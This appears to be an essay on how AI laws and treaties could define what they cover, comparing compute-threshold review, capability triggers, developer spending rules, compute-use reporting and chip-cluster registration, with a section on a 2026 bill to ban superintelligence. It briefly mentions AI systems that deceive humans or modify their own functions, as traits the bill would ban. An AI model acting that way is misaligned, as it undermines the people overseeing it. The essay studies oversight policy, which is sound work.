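Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. From 1990 parties could not import the original CFCs and halons from a non-party, and from 1993 they could not export them to one, unless the non-party showed that it was following the protocol's rules. A country that refused to join would therefore lose foreign customers or suppliers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the protocol has 197 member states and has had no withdrawals. The corresponding trade ban for HFCs doesn't begin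 until 2033.

To get this level of membership, rich countries paid into a fund for developing countries and gave them until 2010 to stop using CFCs, 14 years longer than they gave themselves. The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around mid-century, according to the United Nations (2018).

AI developers can also replace compute with better algorithms, but this substitution helps regulators much less. A refrigerator with HFC-134a keeps food cold without destroying ozone, whereas a developer who switches to a better algorithm still gets the same dangerous model, so *h* is about 1. An adjustment also takes at least a year from proposal to effect. If training efficiency triples every year, a new compute figure would be at least three times too high by the time it applied.

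### Thresholds reviewed on a schedule

California's annual review produces only recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's figure itself. The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the recommendations must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes (section 22757.14 of California's code, on Public.Law). The Commission would use a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The EU provision lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to change the figure, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

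Review mainly helps catch models that fall just below a threshold. It can also cover methods such as distillation if officials are allowed to rewrite the definition as well as the number. Revisions can also remove protections. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature dropped that coverage in March 2026 to match California's wording. Illinois and a federal draft bill use the same 10^26 figure, so if it is out of date, lawmakers have to correct it in several places.

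Negotiators could avoid annual arguments by writing future thresholds into the agreement, as the Montreal parties did with their phase-out dates. The table shows a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year unless the parties vote to stop the cuts. The costs assume the same chips and rental price as the earlier examples.

| Years after the start | Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of the smallest covered run |
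|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.5 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $0.5 million |

If efficiency tripled every year, this schedule would keep covering models of the same ability. But by the third year it would apply to companies that can spend only half a million dollars on a training run. The Center for Data Innovation calls such over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It cites Epoch AI projections that even the fixed 10^26 threshold will cover about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

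Exempting small firms would answer this objection, but it would also exempt a small firm that builds a model as dangerous as last year's most dangerous one. A better answer is to start with a light duty, such as running a standard set of tests, and add further duties only if the results are worrying. The quality of the available tests limits both this design and the next.

### Triggers based on capability

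A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, however its developer built it. The trigger can therefore cover a distilled model, a narrow biological model or a system assembled from several smaller ones. Like the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it doesn't rely on a list of known methods.

The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" already compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The Institute for Progress proposes a trigger based on the ability to automate AI research. Officials would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. A developer that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power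 and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably measure many of these abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous. These properties are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. If finding a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

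The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that well-implemented limits based on overall risk would be ideal, because companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But it also argues that risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

A legal presumption that untested models are dangerous would deal with much of this, because a developer would gain nothing by avoiding the tests. Publishing the tests and pass marks in advance, and having outsiders run the tests, would leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions. The tests would still miss some dangers and would need regular review as models improved.

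### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a very broad bill that would regulate AI by capability. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

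Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

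The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. This leaves few domestic ways around the ban, since a developer couldn't avoid it by using less compute, keeping a model in-house or paying someone else to build it. For other countries, the bill relies on export controls and future agreements.

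Critics object to this breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the first one listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw models that millions of people already use. It would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If the deception clause is as broad as Roll Call's summary suggests, it could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

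Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken warmly about medical breakthroughs. His answer addresses the complaint about the pause better than the one about the precursor list. The sponsors could also reply that they cover today's most advanced models intentionally, because they think those models are already dangerous. That position is consistent, but it doesn't justify covering the poker program.

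More precise drafting could fix much of the problem. The bill could define "greatly accelerate" as a measured increase in the speed of research, and a precursor could lead to a government review instead of a criminal ban. Measuring the increase would be difficult but not hopeless. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research.

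Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

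### Rules on the whole developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect spending at the leading companies to change much more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often.

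Once the law covered a company, the company's duties could extend to everything it did with AI. It might have to regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using, whether those models were new, distilled from others or kept internal. The law could also cover risks that no model-based rule addresses, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable algorithm.

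The spending test also works better than California's revenue test for the company in the earlier example, which trained a large model in 2026 but would not count as a large developer in California until 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover the company in 2026 if it planned to spend more than $1 billion that year.

A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an artificial split would be easy to notice.

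Rules with a spending threshold are less likely to cover dangerous models from smaller companies. A developer could spend $140 million on a training run of 10^26 FLOP and another $600 million on experiments and staff, and still be well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for a world in which many such firms can build dangerous systems, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. Their definition of AI research covers only models meant for a wide range of tasks, so it would exclude a laboratory that builds only biological models.

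Covering few companies is also this design's advantage, because it spares start-ups and lets a government with few AI experts concentrate on the companies most likely to produce something new.

### Reporting how a developer divides its compute

A developer covered by such a rule could still move compute from a restricted project to an unrestricted one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company account for all of its compute. The company would record the chip-hours each task used and who ran it, with details of the data or model involved. It would then convert different chips to a common unit and divide the total into categories:

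- research that makes models more capable;
- other research, including some safety work;
- serving customers;
- checking for misuse;
- idle chips.

The company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. In a slowdown, it uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers.

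This design covers internal work as well as released models, and it counts the compute used for synthetic data, failed experiments and distillation, which training thresholds often miss. It works less well against more efficient algorithms, which could let a company make faster progress with the same 20%.

The hard part is deciding what counts as research on capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define it precisely, so they would have the company describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had placed outside that category. They also consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

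With a 6% error, the method is much better suited to checking a general slowdown than to enforcing a ban on single large runs. The error is small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%, so outsiders could tell whether a company had slowed down. But if the company has a million chips and the error is a share of its total compute, 60,000 chips could be in the wrong category. In the earlier example, about 32,000 chips were enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

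The companies would have to build the record-keeping systems and let auditors see valuable secrets. Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check, since the logs would not include transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid keeping them. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties for false reports.

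### Registering computing clusters

Company accounts can't reveal a project at a company that doesn't report, so registration starts from the chips instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities, where the parties would monitor them. Governments would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within a country.

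The draft borrows from older arms control treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty required its members to list their capital ships and notify each other when they replaced one. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons.

The limit of 16 chips is low because small clusters can still do a lot if they run for long enough. At the speed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would need these times:

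| Training compute | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years |

A cluster of that size can't train a large general model, but it can train a biological model at the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Barnett, whose plan builds on this draft, warns that developers could weaken the limit by spreading training over many permitted clusters. He suggests also capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size limit further, which would make inspections more intrusive.

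Of these designs, only registration would directly help with companies and countries outside the rule. If the chip-making countries took part, they could track every new chip and refuse to supply anyone who wouldn't register, much as the Montreal parties refused to trade with non-members. Barnett thinks new chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

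The burden would fall on many people who pose no danger. A university department or a medium-sized company can own more than 16 such chips and would have to move them to a monitored site. Private individuals rarely own that many, as the draft points out. Governments would also have to let foreigners monitor valuable and sometimes secret facilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, but notes that export controls have already made compute contentious.

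A less demanding version would register only the most advanced chips and leave them where they are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that makers and sellers report each transfer to a registry and that each chip carry a unique digital identifier. A registry would burden universities much less, but it would record only who owned a chip, not what they used it for.

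### Which designs could governments draft in weeks?

The table compares the designs with the four routes described at the start. It assumes that governments enforce each design well.

| Design | Change of form | Staying below a threshold | Moving to another stage | Moving to another company or country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Partly closed | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Capability trigger | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Closed if it covers internal use | Open abroad |
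| Rules on the whole developer | Mostly closed for large firms | Open below the spending line | Closed for large firms | Closed for subsidiaries only |
| Compute reporting | Partly closed | Mostly closed for firms that report | Closed for firms that report | Open |
| Cluster registration | Open to better algorithms | Partly closed | Mostly closed for training | Mostly closed if chip makers join |

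A review clause is the easiest design to draft quickly, because negotiators could adapt the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which is less than a page long. It also suits a hurried agreement, since haste seems to affect a treaty's numerical limits more than its general scope. Negotiators would still have to decide who votes and what happens when a vote fails.

Legislators could also write a developer-level rule in weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is two sentences long, and the law on connected companies already exists. In a treaty, each government could apply the rule to its own companies, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as spending on AI.

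Governments could quickly require companies to keep compute records and publish rough totals, but the definitions and extra auditing behind the 6% figure would take longer. Cluster registration already has a full draft, so negotiators could agree within weeks to declare large data centres and give notice of chip transfers. Inspections of military sites would probably take much longer, as they did for nuclear tests.

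A good capability trigger is the least likely to be ready, because the tests are harder to develop than the legal text is to write. Within a few weeks, negotiators could agree on a body to choose the tests, a deadline for it and a compute threshold to use in the meantime.
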